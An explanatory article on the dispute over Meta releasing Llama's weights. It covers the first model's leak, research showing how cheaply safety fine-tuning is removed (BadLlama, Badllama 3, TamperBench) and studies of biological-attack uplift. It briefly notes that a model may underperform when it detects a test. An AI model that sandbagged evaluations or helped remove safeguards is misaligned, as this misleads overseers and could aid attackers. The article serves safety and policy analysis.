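# Is It Responsible to Release Llama's Weights? The Dispute Between Meta and Its Critics

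## What did Meta release, and what control does it lose when weights are public?

Llama is Meta's family of large language models, which are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word in a sequence. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep their leading models on servers that they or their partners control, and people use them over the internet. In 2023, Meta let outsiders download Llama and run it on their own machines. Critics called this irresponsible because Meta cannot supervise how people use a downloaded model or take it back. Meta answered that openness makes AI safer and stops a few companies from controlling it.

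Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and controlling shareholder, made the final decisions. The policy's best-known champion was Yann LeCun, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who was Meta's chief AI scientist when Llama came out. He had founded the company's research lab, FAIR, in 2013. FAIR built the first Llama, and a separate product group, GenAI, built the later ones. The critics include two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley; the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish, who later helped make BadLlama, a version of Llama 2 with its safety training removed; and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who warned the Senate in July 2023 about AI and biological weapons.

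### What is in the download

People who download Llama get mainly a very large file of numbers called weights. These are set during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion weights, which take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model without Meta's help. They can also train it further, which changes the weights and therefore the model's behaviour.

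Developers produce the weights in two main stages. In pre-training, the long and costly stage, they train the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and it acquires most of its knowledge and abilities. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that they used 2 trillion tokens (pieces of words) and 3.3 million hours of chip time for the whole family, or almost 380 years on a single chip.

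Fine-tuning comes afterwards and is much cheaper. Annotators write good answers for the model to imitate. They then compare pairs of the model's own answers, and the developers adjust the weights towards the kind people prefer. Safety fine-tuning is the part that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Meta also had testers try to provoke bad answers from Llama 2, and used their findings in further training. On the smallest model, the number of successful attacks per tester per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45. On a test of toxic language, the largest model's share of toxic outputs fell from 24.6% to 0.01% after fine-tuning.

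Those figures are for the chat model as Meta shipped it. Meta also published the pre-trained version, so anyone who wanted Llama 2 without safety fine-tuning could download that instead.

Other protections, called system-level safeguards, are separate from the weights. They are the filters and monitoring that a model's operator places around it. Meta released sample code for filtering Llama 2's inputs and outputs, but the operator decides whether to use it.

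Meta calls its Llama releases "open source", but "open-weight" is more accurate. The Open Source Initiative argues in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* that an open-source licence may not discriminate against persons, groups or fields of activity, and that the Llama 2 terms do. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need a separate licence from Meta. Meta also forbids using Llama 2 to improve other language models (Fortune, 2023), and its acceptable use policy prohibits using it for crime or warfare.

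Meta did not publish the training data either. Touvron and colleagues write that it contained nothing from Meta's products, while Goldman (2024), in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, writes that it included Facebook and Instagram material. Outsiders cannot tell from the weights which account is right. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Goldman that the complaint about the name reminded him of people who think vinyl is the only true way to listen to music, and that only a handful of scientific and low-performing models would meet the definition.

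### Who keeps control

Most of the differences in control between closed and open-weight models follow from where requests are processed. Every request to a closed model goes to a computer run by the developer or its partner, while a user can run an open-weight model on their own machine without sending requests anywhere else.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model on a user's machine |
|---|---|---|
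| Monitoring use | The developer can log and inspect requests | Only the user sees them |
| Cutting off a user | The developer closes the account | Meta can sue over the licence, if it learns who the user is |
| Correcting a fault | The developer replaces the model on its servers, for everyone at once | Meta publishes a new version, and each user chooses whether to switch |
| Withdrawing the model | The developer turns it off | Meta can remove its own download page; existing copies still work |

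Many people rent open-weight models from hosting companies, which can log requests and close accounts much as OpenAI can. But if one host turns a user away, the user can try another or download the weights.

The licence is a weak substitute for the ability to cut off access. David Evan Harris, a former research manager for responsible AI at Meta, told Nover in *Why Meta opened up*, "The threat of lawsuit is the enforcement." That threat may well restrain Google or TikTok, but it seems unlikely to restrain a fraudster whom Meta cannot identify.

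In a US Senate letter (2023) to Zuckerberg, Blumenthal and Hawley acknowledged that people had used ChatGPT, a closed model, for malware, phishing and fraud. But they argued that a central developer can respond to abuse by updating the model, whereas a released model "will always be available to bad actors". One of their examples shows this difference. Researchers at Stanford built a chatbot, Alpaca, from the first LLaMA, and took it down soon afterwards because it gave false and troubling answers. They could take Alpaca down because they ran the service themselves, but nobody could withdraw the LLaMA weights it was built on.

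Some customers want the supplier to give up this control. Goldman gives the examples of a law firm that trains and owns a specialised model, and a healthcare company that needs to audit how a model handles its data. Meta cannot watch, alter or switch off their copies of the model, or those of anyone else who has the file.

### The first LLaMA and its leak

Meta did not originally plan to release the first model to everyone. In November 2022, FAIR released Galactica, a model for scientific text, which cited papers that did not exist and wrote about the benefits of eating crushed glass. Its makers shut it down after three days of criticism. Before the next release, according to Nover, Meta's lawyers warned that criminals and foreign adversaries might exploit an open model and that regulators would take an interest.

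Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in *Introducing LLaMA*. The model came in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion weights, under a noncommercial licence. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry had to apply for access, and Meta decided case by case. Meta said these restrictions were meant to prevent misuse.

This lasted about a week. According to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, the weights appeared on the message board 4chan on 3 March as a torrent, which lets downloaders pass copies of a file to one another. When Vice published *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta did not deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. It also sent takedown requests, including one to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that alleged copyright infringement. The copy on GitHub went offline,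 but others kept circulating. Clegg later said the attempt to restrict access to LLaMA was like Swiss cheese.

The clearest evidence that release is irreversible comes from a release that Meta had tried to restrict. Once a single copy got out, neither vetting recipients nor going after individual websites helped.

Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg on 6 June, alleging that Meta should have known the model would spread, appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk beforehand, and had done little to stop LLaMA from assisting with crime. They wrote that ChatGPT refused a user's request for a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son in need of money, while LLaMA complied. They asked what safeguards Meta had considered and whether it had any rule for when a model is too capable to release.

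The letter makes a stronger case about process than about harm. It is no surprise that ChatGPT refused where LLaMA did not, since ChatGPT was a finished product with safety fine-tuning and LLaMA was a pre-trained model. But this also means that Meta had released a model without that safety fine-tuning. The senators could point to little actual misuse of LLaMA beyond automated conversations on the dating app Tinder, though they said it was "easy to imagine" spammers and cybercriminals adopting it. They also granted that open models help outsiders find flaws and keep a few firms from dominating the field. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, beyond reaffirming Meta's commitment to open science.

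### The decision on Llama 2

LeCun told Goldman that he and other Meta leaders were surprised by the demand from developers after the leak, some of whom said the model could create a whole industry. The leadership began holding weekly calls on whether to open the next version.

Goldman names LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who then led FAIR, as the advocates of a wide release. They expected outside developers to improve the model faster and more cheaply than Meta could alone, while it lagged behind its rivals. Other executives asked how Meta would charge for something it had given away, and what its legal position would be if somebody used the model for hacking. LeCun later said in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* that he and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, argued vehemently for release until Zuckerberg said, "Yeah, we're going to open source Llama 2. Tell me how." The two versions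 are compatible, but both rely heavily on people who won the argument. The opponents remain unnamed, and it is hard to tell how much of the discussion concerned harm to the public rather than to Meta.

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 for research and commercial use. It took more precautions than with the first model. It fine-tuned the chat versions for safety, had outside testers attack them, and held back a 34-billion-weight version because it had not had time to test it sufficiently. These precautions restored none of the controls in the table above, which Meta this time gave up deliberately.

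LeCun pressed Meta to open Llama 2 but had not worked on any Llama model, he posted in November 2025, according to Blockchain.News' *Yann LeCun Clarifies Role in Llama AI Models* (2025). He wrote that about a dozen FAIR researchers in Paris made the first Llama and that GenAI made Llama 2, 3 and 4. From Llama 2 onwards, then, the models came from people whose job was to put AI into Meta's products, though the two groups overlapped. Zuckerberg had drawn on FAIR staff to set up the product team, and Hugo Touvron was lead author on both of the first two Llama papers.

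### From Llama to Muse

Llama 3 followed in April and July 2024, and its largest version matched or beat the best closed models at the time on several benchmarks. Zuckerberg defended the policy in a public letter that July. The release of Llama 4 in April 2025 went badly. LeCun has since admitted that the published benchmark results were misleading, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

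In July 2025 the New York Times reported, in a passage quoted by the writer M.G. Siegler, that leaders of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs had discussed abandoning Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, in favour of a closed one. BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness* includes a spokesperson's reply that Meta's position was "unchanged" and that it had never released everything it developed.

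LeCun's departure from Meta after 12 years became public that November. He disagreed with the company mostly about research. He does not believe that language models lead to human-level intelligence, and he told French Tech Journal that Meta had pulled FAIR into short-term work on Llama and talked of restricting publications. Fortune (2025) reported that his new company, AMI Labs, planned to be based in Paris with LeCun as executive chairman. He no longer speaks for Meta but still argues for open models.

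On 8 April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark, the first model in a new family succeeding Llama, and kept its weights private. It returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight model small enough to run on a home computer with one graphics card. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) gives its licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with none of Llama's limits on who may use the model or for what. Open Magazine's *Meta Just Put a 30B AI Model on Your Laptop* (2026) listed a larger model, Muse Spark 1.2, as upcoming at the time.

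Meta released those weights on 15 October 2026 under the name Muse Spark Open, as the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms. The model has 816 billion weights, uses 42 billion of them at a time, and runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Its licence again has commercial limits. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) counts it as the second open-weight Muse, after Glimmer. Three days before the release, Meta had launched Muse Wonder, which it rates as more capable. Meta now seems to keep its strongest model closed and release the weights of a weaker one.

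Meta acknowledges in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that open weights carry their own considerations, and says it gave the model additional safety training for that reason. The release also included tools for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the same methods developers use for safety training.

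## How easily can a Llama model's safety training be removed?

In 2023, researchers removed Llama 2's safety training for under $200, and by mid-2024 doing the same to Llama 3 cost less than $3. They used the same kind of training that Meta uses to teach refusals, but with different examples. How much an attacker gains from this is much harder to estimate.

### Why the refusals go and the abilities stay

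Safety fine-tuning mostly changes when a model uses the knowledge it gained in pre-training, not the knowledge itself. A chat model that declines to write a phishing email is still able to write one. Anyone who has the weights can therefore train the model a little more to comply with such requests, while leaving the rest of it almost unchanged. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 passage in which Jain and colleagues describe fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath.

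Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, and researchers have also used OpenAI's service to weaken its models' refusals. But OpenAI can screen the training examples that customers send, which Meta cannot do for a downloaded Llama.

### BadLlama

Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023), in *BadLlama*, tried to remove the safety training from the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2-Chat. Most of them worked at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous uses of AI. They spent less than $200 on computing, then gave the modified model 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public test. They ran the same test on the original model and on WizardLM-uncensored, a version of Llama 2 that other developers had trained without guardrails and published. The table gives the share of instructions that each model still refused after one, two and three attempts.

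| Model | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 99.03% | 98.84% | 98.65% |
| WizardLM-uncensored | 13.26% | 5.00% | 2.11% |
| BadLlama | 2.11% | 0.38% | 0% |

The researchers built their own benchmark, RefusalBench, because 24 of AdvBench's instructions were slight variations on a single question about bombs and it neglected large-scale harms such as biological weapons. RefusalBench has 783 requests about weapons, cybercrime, harassment, hate speech, homicide, other illicit activities and misinformation. Three contractors judged the answers without knowing which model had produced them, and the researchers settled the 3% of cases where the contractors disagreed. BadLlama followed about 99.5% of requests in most categories and 90% of those for hate speech, while Llama 2-Chat refused almost everything.

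On eight standard tests of general ability, BadLlama did slightly worse than the original on most and slightly better on one. The researchers kept its weights, training data and method private so that others could not misuse them.

BadLlama also compares its costs with Meta's. Meta used 368,640 hours of chip time to pre-train the 13B model, which at $1.50 an hour comes to $552,960. The researchers spent less than $200, so pre-training cost more than 2,700 times as much. These figures cover computing but not wages. The comparison is also with pre-training, not with the safety training that the researchers removed. But pre-training seems the right comparison for judging a release, because Meta gave away a pre-trained model that a fraudster could not have paid to train.

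### Larger and newer models

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, removed the safety training from the largest Llama 2 model for under $200 with a single chip. In the revised version of their paper, the original model refused 744 of the 783 RefusalBench requests and the fine-tuned model refused 5. The fine-tuned model's scores on two tests of general ability each rose by one percentage point. The first version of the paper counted only 618 refusals from the original model, so these rates are imprecise, but the drop is very large on either count.

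The cost then fell sharply. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) removed the safety training from the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 in five minutes for less than $0.50, and from the 70-billion-weight version in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Newer methods cut those times to one minute and 30 minutes, respectively. A free cloud service was enough for the smaller model.

The changes that remove the safety training fit in a file of under 100 megabytes, which others can add to their own copies of Llama 3, so only one person needs the skill to make them. Volkov notes that within 20 days of the model's release, somebody outside Palisade had published a high-quality version of Llama 3 70B with the safety training removed.

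*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, measures whether removing safety training matters more in larger models. It covers five Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion weights. Each model's score is its accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions multiplied by the share of openly dangerous requests it complied with. The biology questions are harmless in themselves but stand in for knowledge useful in making weapons. The "safety gap" is the change in this score after the model's safety training is removed.

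Accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safety training barely changed it. Compliance rose from under 5% for most of the original models to as much as 95%. At 95% compliance, a stripped model with 55% accuracy would score 0.52 and one with 85% accuracy would score 0.81, whereas most of the originals scored below 0.05 at every size. The gap between original and stripped models therefore widens with size, because larger models have more knowledge that becomes available when they stop refusing. Developers can't measure this gap if they test only the version with its safeguards on.

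Dombrowski and colleagues also qualify the finding that models perform just as well after their safeguards are removed. Fine-tuning to remove safeguards usually made answers to harmless open-ended trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, though the drop was smaller in larger models. This loss had not shown up on multiple-choice tests. An attacker could avoid it by using a different technique, which involves no training and left quality about the same.

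### What the refusal figures leave out

These experiments establish that refusals are cheap to remove. They do much less to establish that the stripped models are dangerous.

Gade and colleagues counted refusals on AdvBench by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", so a model that produced nonsense would have counted as compliant. Volkov gives the same warning about the measure in *Badllama 3*, which shows whether the model tried to reply, not how good the reply was. The blinded raters on RefusalBench were an improvement, but they too judged whether the model had refused.

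Gade and colleagues had one person rate each answer as completely unhelpful, moderately helpful or very helpful. BadLlama's average fell between moderately and very helpful. This is decent evidence that it complied with the requests, but weak evidence that its instructions for making a weapon would work, since an answer can look very helpful and be wrong. The biology questions in the FAR.AI study test real knowledge, but Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their score will be too high if models do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless substitutes.

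How much removing the safety training matters depends on the intended misuse. Llama 2 could already write fluent English, so its refusals were the main obstacle to using it for scam emails. Gade and colleagues expected the worst uses of Llama 2 to be phishing, harassment, persuasion and disinformation. Building a biological weapon also requires correct technical detail and laboratory work, and refusal rates don't measure whether a model provides real help with that. In 2024, Lermen and colleagues described the misuse risks of current models as "limited" but expected much more dangerous models to follow.

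### An "uncensored" Llama 2 was already public

WizardLM-uncensored was on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, before Gade and colleagues published their paper. It followed 60% to 80% of the RefusalBench requests in each category. Most models like it start from the pre-trained Llama 2, so their makers have no refusals to remove.

Meta's defenders can argue that BadLlama changed little, because a criminal who wanted a compliant Llama 2 could already download one, as well as versions of Falcon, a non-Meta model, without guardrails. They could add that if these models had caused serious harm, critics should have been able to point to it. Gade and colleagues anticipated this objection and answered that criminals had not had much time to adopt the new models. That answer was reasonable in October 2023 but gets weaker every year.

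The critics can answer that WizardLM-uncensored shows people removing safety training outside the laboratory. Within months of the release, developers were giving away versions of Llama 2 that they had trained not to refuse requests. Llama 2 70B was also the most capable open-weight model when it came out, so Falcon was not a full substitute. The critics seem right that the safeguard is weak, but this does not settle how much harm the release causes. The public models make BadLlama less alarming because it was not a new kind of model, but they also make it hard to argue that safety fine-tuning made Llama 2 safe to release. People have now fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

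### Meta's reply: most people use hosted systems

Meta's case also relies on safeguards outside the weights. In *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum*, Zuckerberg (2023) told a meeting convened by US senators that cloud companies were helping Meta by putting more filters around its released models, and that "most people will actually use" these filtered systems.

He is probably right about most people. Running a large model takes expensive hardware and some skill, and a company that builds a chatbot for its customers has its own reasons to want filters. These system-level safeguards can stop a curious teenager on a hosted service or keep a business from embarrassing itself. But Meta depends on others to add them. New America's *Responsible Use* (2023) criticises the guide that Meta published with Llama 2 for placing "a huge amount of trust on downstream developers" while giving them rather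 vague advice.

Critics answer that an attacker will not install the filters. Casper and colleagues call such tools valuable to release with a model but trivial for its users to disable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) grants that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and places the concern with "highly motivated malicious actors". Zuckerberg's point about what most people use hardly matters if the fear is one competent group with a biological weapon.

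A fair comparison with closed models, though, has to account for their failures too. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that even heavily protected closed models remain open to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into complying. Lermen and colleagues found that a simple jailbreak cut Llama 2-Chat's refusal rate to between 35% and 55% without any change to the weights. The difference is that OpenAI can notice a jailbreak of its closed models and block it.

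### Training a model to resist tampering

Meta could try to make Llama's safety training harder to remove after download by simulating attempts to undo it during training, and adjusting the weights so that those attempts fail or take much longer. Developers of such safeguards often report that their defences withstand thousands of steps of hostile training, where a step is one small update to the weights. Casper and colleagues find that even the best withstand only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them.

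Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest of these outside tests, *TamperBench*. They attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways and searched for the most effective version of each attack. Five of the models were variants of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened against tampering. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They graded the answers from 0 to 1 on how compliant, specific and convincing they were. This is a better measure than searching for apologies, although a convincing answer can still be false.

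Every model, including the five hardened ones, failed, scoring above 0.74 under the most effective attack. These are worst-case results, and a less skilled attacker would do less well, but could keep trying unobserved on a private copy.

The additional safety training in Muse Spark Open will protect ordinary users but do little against someone who sets out to remove it, unless it works much better than the defences tested in TamperBench.

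Developers have also tried "unlearning", or training a finished model to lose particular knowledge. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) concludes that these techniques obscure hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. Researchers have restored it with very little further training on unrelated material.

### Leaving the knowledge out

The more promising idea is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They used a list of key terms to flag documents that might relate to biological threats. In the strictest version, they discarded everything flagged, about 8% of the main training data. In another, they used a small classifier to check some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed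 for training, and the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. An attacker faces a different problem here than with BadLlama, where the model already had the knowledge.

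A Llama model's safety training is fairly easy to remove. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The greater obstacle may be getting good training data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the biology, chemistry and cyber datasets used in tests of such training cost over $200,000 to make, even though they are fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material.

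The researchers could also get around the filtering by giving the model a relevant passage, which it could then use perfectly well. Adding a second defence that disrupts the model's handling of such passages helped, but nothing they tested withstood further training combined with a supplied passage. The model may add less in that case, though, because an attacker who has already found the right passage could simply read it.

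Filtering seems to suit little besides specialised science. It has not reliably prevented toxic writing or compliance with harmful requests, and it could hardly remove a model's ability to write a persuasive email. The experiments also used small models and mostly multiple-choice questions. Casper and colleagues cite one ineffective attempt at filtering in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), from AE Studio and Anthropic, describes a newer method that would let a developer publish a model without its sensitive knowledge. The method adds a separate group of weights for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, most or all of the learning happens in the virology weights. The developer can later delete those weights and could in principle release what remains, while keeping the full model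 for vetted laboratories.

In tests on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code, deleting a module removed knowledge of a subject nearly as well as never training on it. Further training intended to restore that knowledge recovered little of it after deletion, but almost all of it after unlearning. Measured against a model trained on all the data, the effect of deletion grew as models increased from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The larger models were still better at the deleted subjects than the smaller ones.

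Amodei, whose company sells closed models, named this work in an Anthropic statement in July 2026 as a possible way to make open-weight models safer, but it is still far from being one. Muse Spark Open has more than 160 times as many weights as the largest model in the experiments. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary, and the company has not used the method in any Claude model. The researchers tested how well their models predicted text, not whether the models could help with a real task, and they have not yet worked out how to turn such a model into a chat assistant. Some dangerous abilities may also be too entangled with useful ones to separate. Cybersecurity is an obvious candidate, because programmers need much the same knowledge to fix a flaw as attackers need to exploit it.

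## How much do released weights add to the risk of biological and other attacks?

An attacker who strips the safety training from Llama may gain little if a search engine or an older model would have been just as useful. The dispute is therefore about marginal risk, which is the expected harm with a release minus the expected harm without it. Expected harm is the sum, over all possible attacks, of each attack's probability multiplied by the damage it would do.

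Biology gets so much attention because a biological attack could do enormous damage. In an invented example, an attack would kill a million people and a release raises its probability by one in 10,000, which adds 100 expected deaths. No experiment on volunteers could detect a change in probability that small. Experiments can measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than with their other resources, but marginal risk also depends on how many people attempt an attack and what defences they meet.

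### What a full assessment needs

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing an open model. The assessor names the attack and the likely attacker, then describes how common the harm already is and what defences exist. The fourth step is to give evidence of what open models add, compared with closed models, web search or other tools. The assessor then considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

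Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies and found six incomplete. Four of the seven, including those on phishing and biological weapons, had no evidence on the fourth step. Kapoor and colleagues consider these studies insufficient to show that open models increase the risk, but don't call them wrong. In their own preliminary analyses, they found that the added risk was low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, where open image models had already done documented harm.

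One of the 25 authors, Joelle Pineau, had argued inside Meta for releasing Llama 2. The framework is still sensible, but it leaves open who should bear the burden of proof when nobody has made the comparison. In that case, neither Meta nor its critics have shown whether there is a risk.

### Amodei's forecast and a test of Llama 2

A week after Meta released Llama 2, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told senators that some steps in making biological weapons required knowledge that people could not find on Google or in textbooks (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript: Senate Hearing on Principles for AI Regulation*). He said that current AI tools could supply part of this knowledge, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw a "substantial risk" that AI would fill in all the missing pieces and enable many more people to carry out large-scale attacks.

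Amodei was talking about AI in general. That October, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) tested the concern on Llama in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. They gave 17 people, ranging from complete non-experts to graduate students in biology, one to three hours to work out how to obtain a historical pandemic virus. The participants put openly malicious questions to two versions of Llama 2 70B: Meta's chat model and an "uncensored" one that the researchers had trained further on virology papers. They could also search the web.

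Meta's version refused almost every such request, while the uncensored one nearly always tried to help. None of the participants got all the information they needed, though one came very close. The researchers then questioned the uncensored model themselves and got every key piece in under an hour. But they already knew what to ask and which answers to ignore, whereas the participants wasted a lot of time on invented citations and false facts.

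The main objection is that the study had no group that had only internet access. The researchers compared a model that refuses with one that complies, which measures the effect of safety training but not how much the compliant model added to a web search. Kapoor and colleagues made this criticism and also pointed out that information may not be the main obstacle to an attack.

Gopal and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They argued that Llama 2 saved people the work of finding and understanding information, without claiming that the information was unavailable elsewhere, and that people are more likely to attempt something that looks feasible. This argument is reasonable, and it concerns how many people try, which most uplift studies ignore. Still, a control group could have measured the time saved. The researchers also conceded that openly releasing current models arguably did not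 yet do more harm than good, so their case against releasing weights depended on their confidence that releasing future models would.

### Trials with an internet-only group

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study by the think tank RAND, did have a control group. Teams of three planned an attack over seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work each. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. RAND concluded that the models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack.

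Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned against treating the study as conclusive. Walsh gives the number of teams as 15 and other accounts give 12, but with either number, a few unusually good or bad teams could hide a real effect. The models also still had their safeguards, and some teams struggled to get past their refusals, so the study is a poor guide to how much risk a Llama model with its safeguards removed would add.

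In a 2024 test of GPT-4, OpenAI avoided refusals by giving participants a research version with fewer safeguards. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant.

Meta reported its own tests in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Pairs of people with little or moderate training had six hours to plan a chemical or biological attack, using either the internet alone or the internet and Llama 3. Meta found that the pairs with Llama 3 did not do significantly better, and judged the risk from release to be low. It said it had checked that the sample was large enough but did not publish the number of pairs, so outsiders can't tell how large an effect the test could have missed. A separate hacking test with 62 Meta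 employees also found no significant benefit from using the model.

All three tests scored only written plans or answers. They are decent evidence that the models of 2023 and early 2024 didn't greatly improve an amateur's chances of carrying out an attack, but weak evidence about smaller effects.

### Better answers, little change in the laboratory

More recent trials found that newer models help novices a lot with biology problems on a computer but much less with work in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard problems of the first kind, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed. The models often did better alone than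 with a novice using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Nearly 90% of the novices using models reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, without instruction, on tasks that together model the making of a virus. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

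That result offers limited reassurance because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. They calculated that, at the actual rates, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through each procedure. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely for these people and these models.

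Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI group's belief that the models were helping weakened over the weeks. In an account published by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's researchers writes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but that it remained unclear whether a novice could use such answers to do laboratory work.

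People with some university training in biology may be a greater worry than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that they may benefit more from AI because they can ask precise questions and judge the replies. In a 2026 Anthropic trial, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on attack plans when using AI and 0.37 with only the internet, though none of their plans was fully workable. That is a significant effect, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that only Anthropic runs such trials and that nobody outside the company can replicate them. It adds that a model may underperform if it detects a test, which would make the measured uplift too low.

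### How the forecast fared

The two to three years Amodei gave ended between July 2025 and July 2026. By the start of that period, developers had begun to treat some of their models as potentially dangerous. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025, partly because participants in its trials made notably better plans for acquiring biological weapons when they used the model. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as having "High" biological capability, its label for a model that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. In August it treated GPT-5 the same way.

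These ratings are precautionary and don't demonstrate that a novice could succeed. The laboratory trial took place almost exactly two years after Amodei's testimony, and AI had clearly not filled in all the missing pieces for its participants. So he seems to have been right about the spread of expert knowledge, but the stronger part of his forecast, that many more people would become able to carry out an attack, remains unproven. The much stronger models of late 2026 might produce a different result. His forecast is hard to refute because he predicted a risk, and the absence of a catastrophe isn't enough to show that the risk wasn't real.

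### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Most developers test an open-weight model in the form they release, but before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out what a skilled attacker could turn it into. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) removed the model's refusals, trained it on biology problems and taught it to use a web browser more effectively. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They trained it separately for hacking.

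The biology training helped considerably, partly because the model stopped refusing. The model still scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests and was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On four outside tests, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. The version trained for hacking also scored below o3, and it solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI judged the added risk small and released the model.

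This is a much better test than counting refusals, since it assumes the attacker will remove them. Some of its weaknesses exaggerate the risk of releasing gpt-oss, and others understate it. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same hostile training, which makes gpt-oss look worse by comparison. They also used small datasets and simple tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. Also, o3 was a closed model, so an open model with the same scores would be riskier.

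### Each release measured against the last

Marginal risk depends heavily on what the new model is compared with. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of success with existing tools, and a developer may release any model that adds no more than three percentage points to the chance with the tools available at the time. If five developers in turn each release a model that adds two points, every release passes, but together they double the attacker's chance to 20%.

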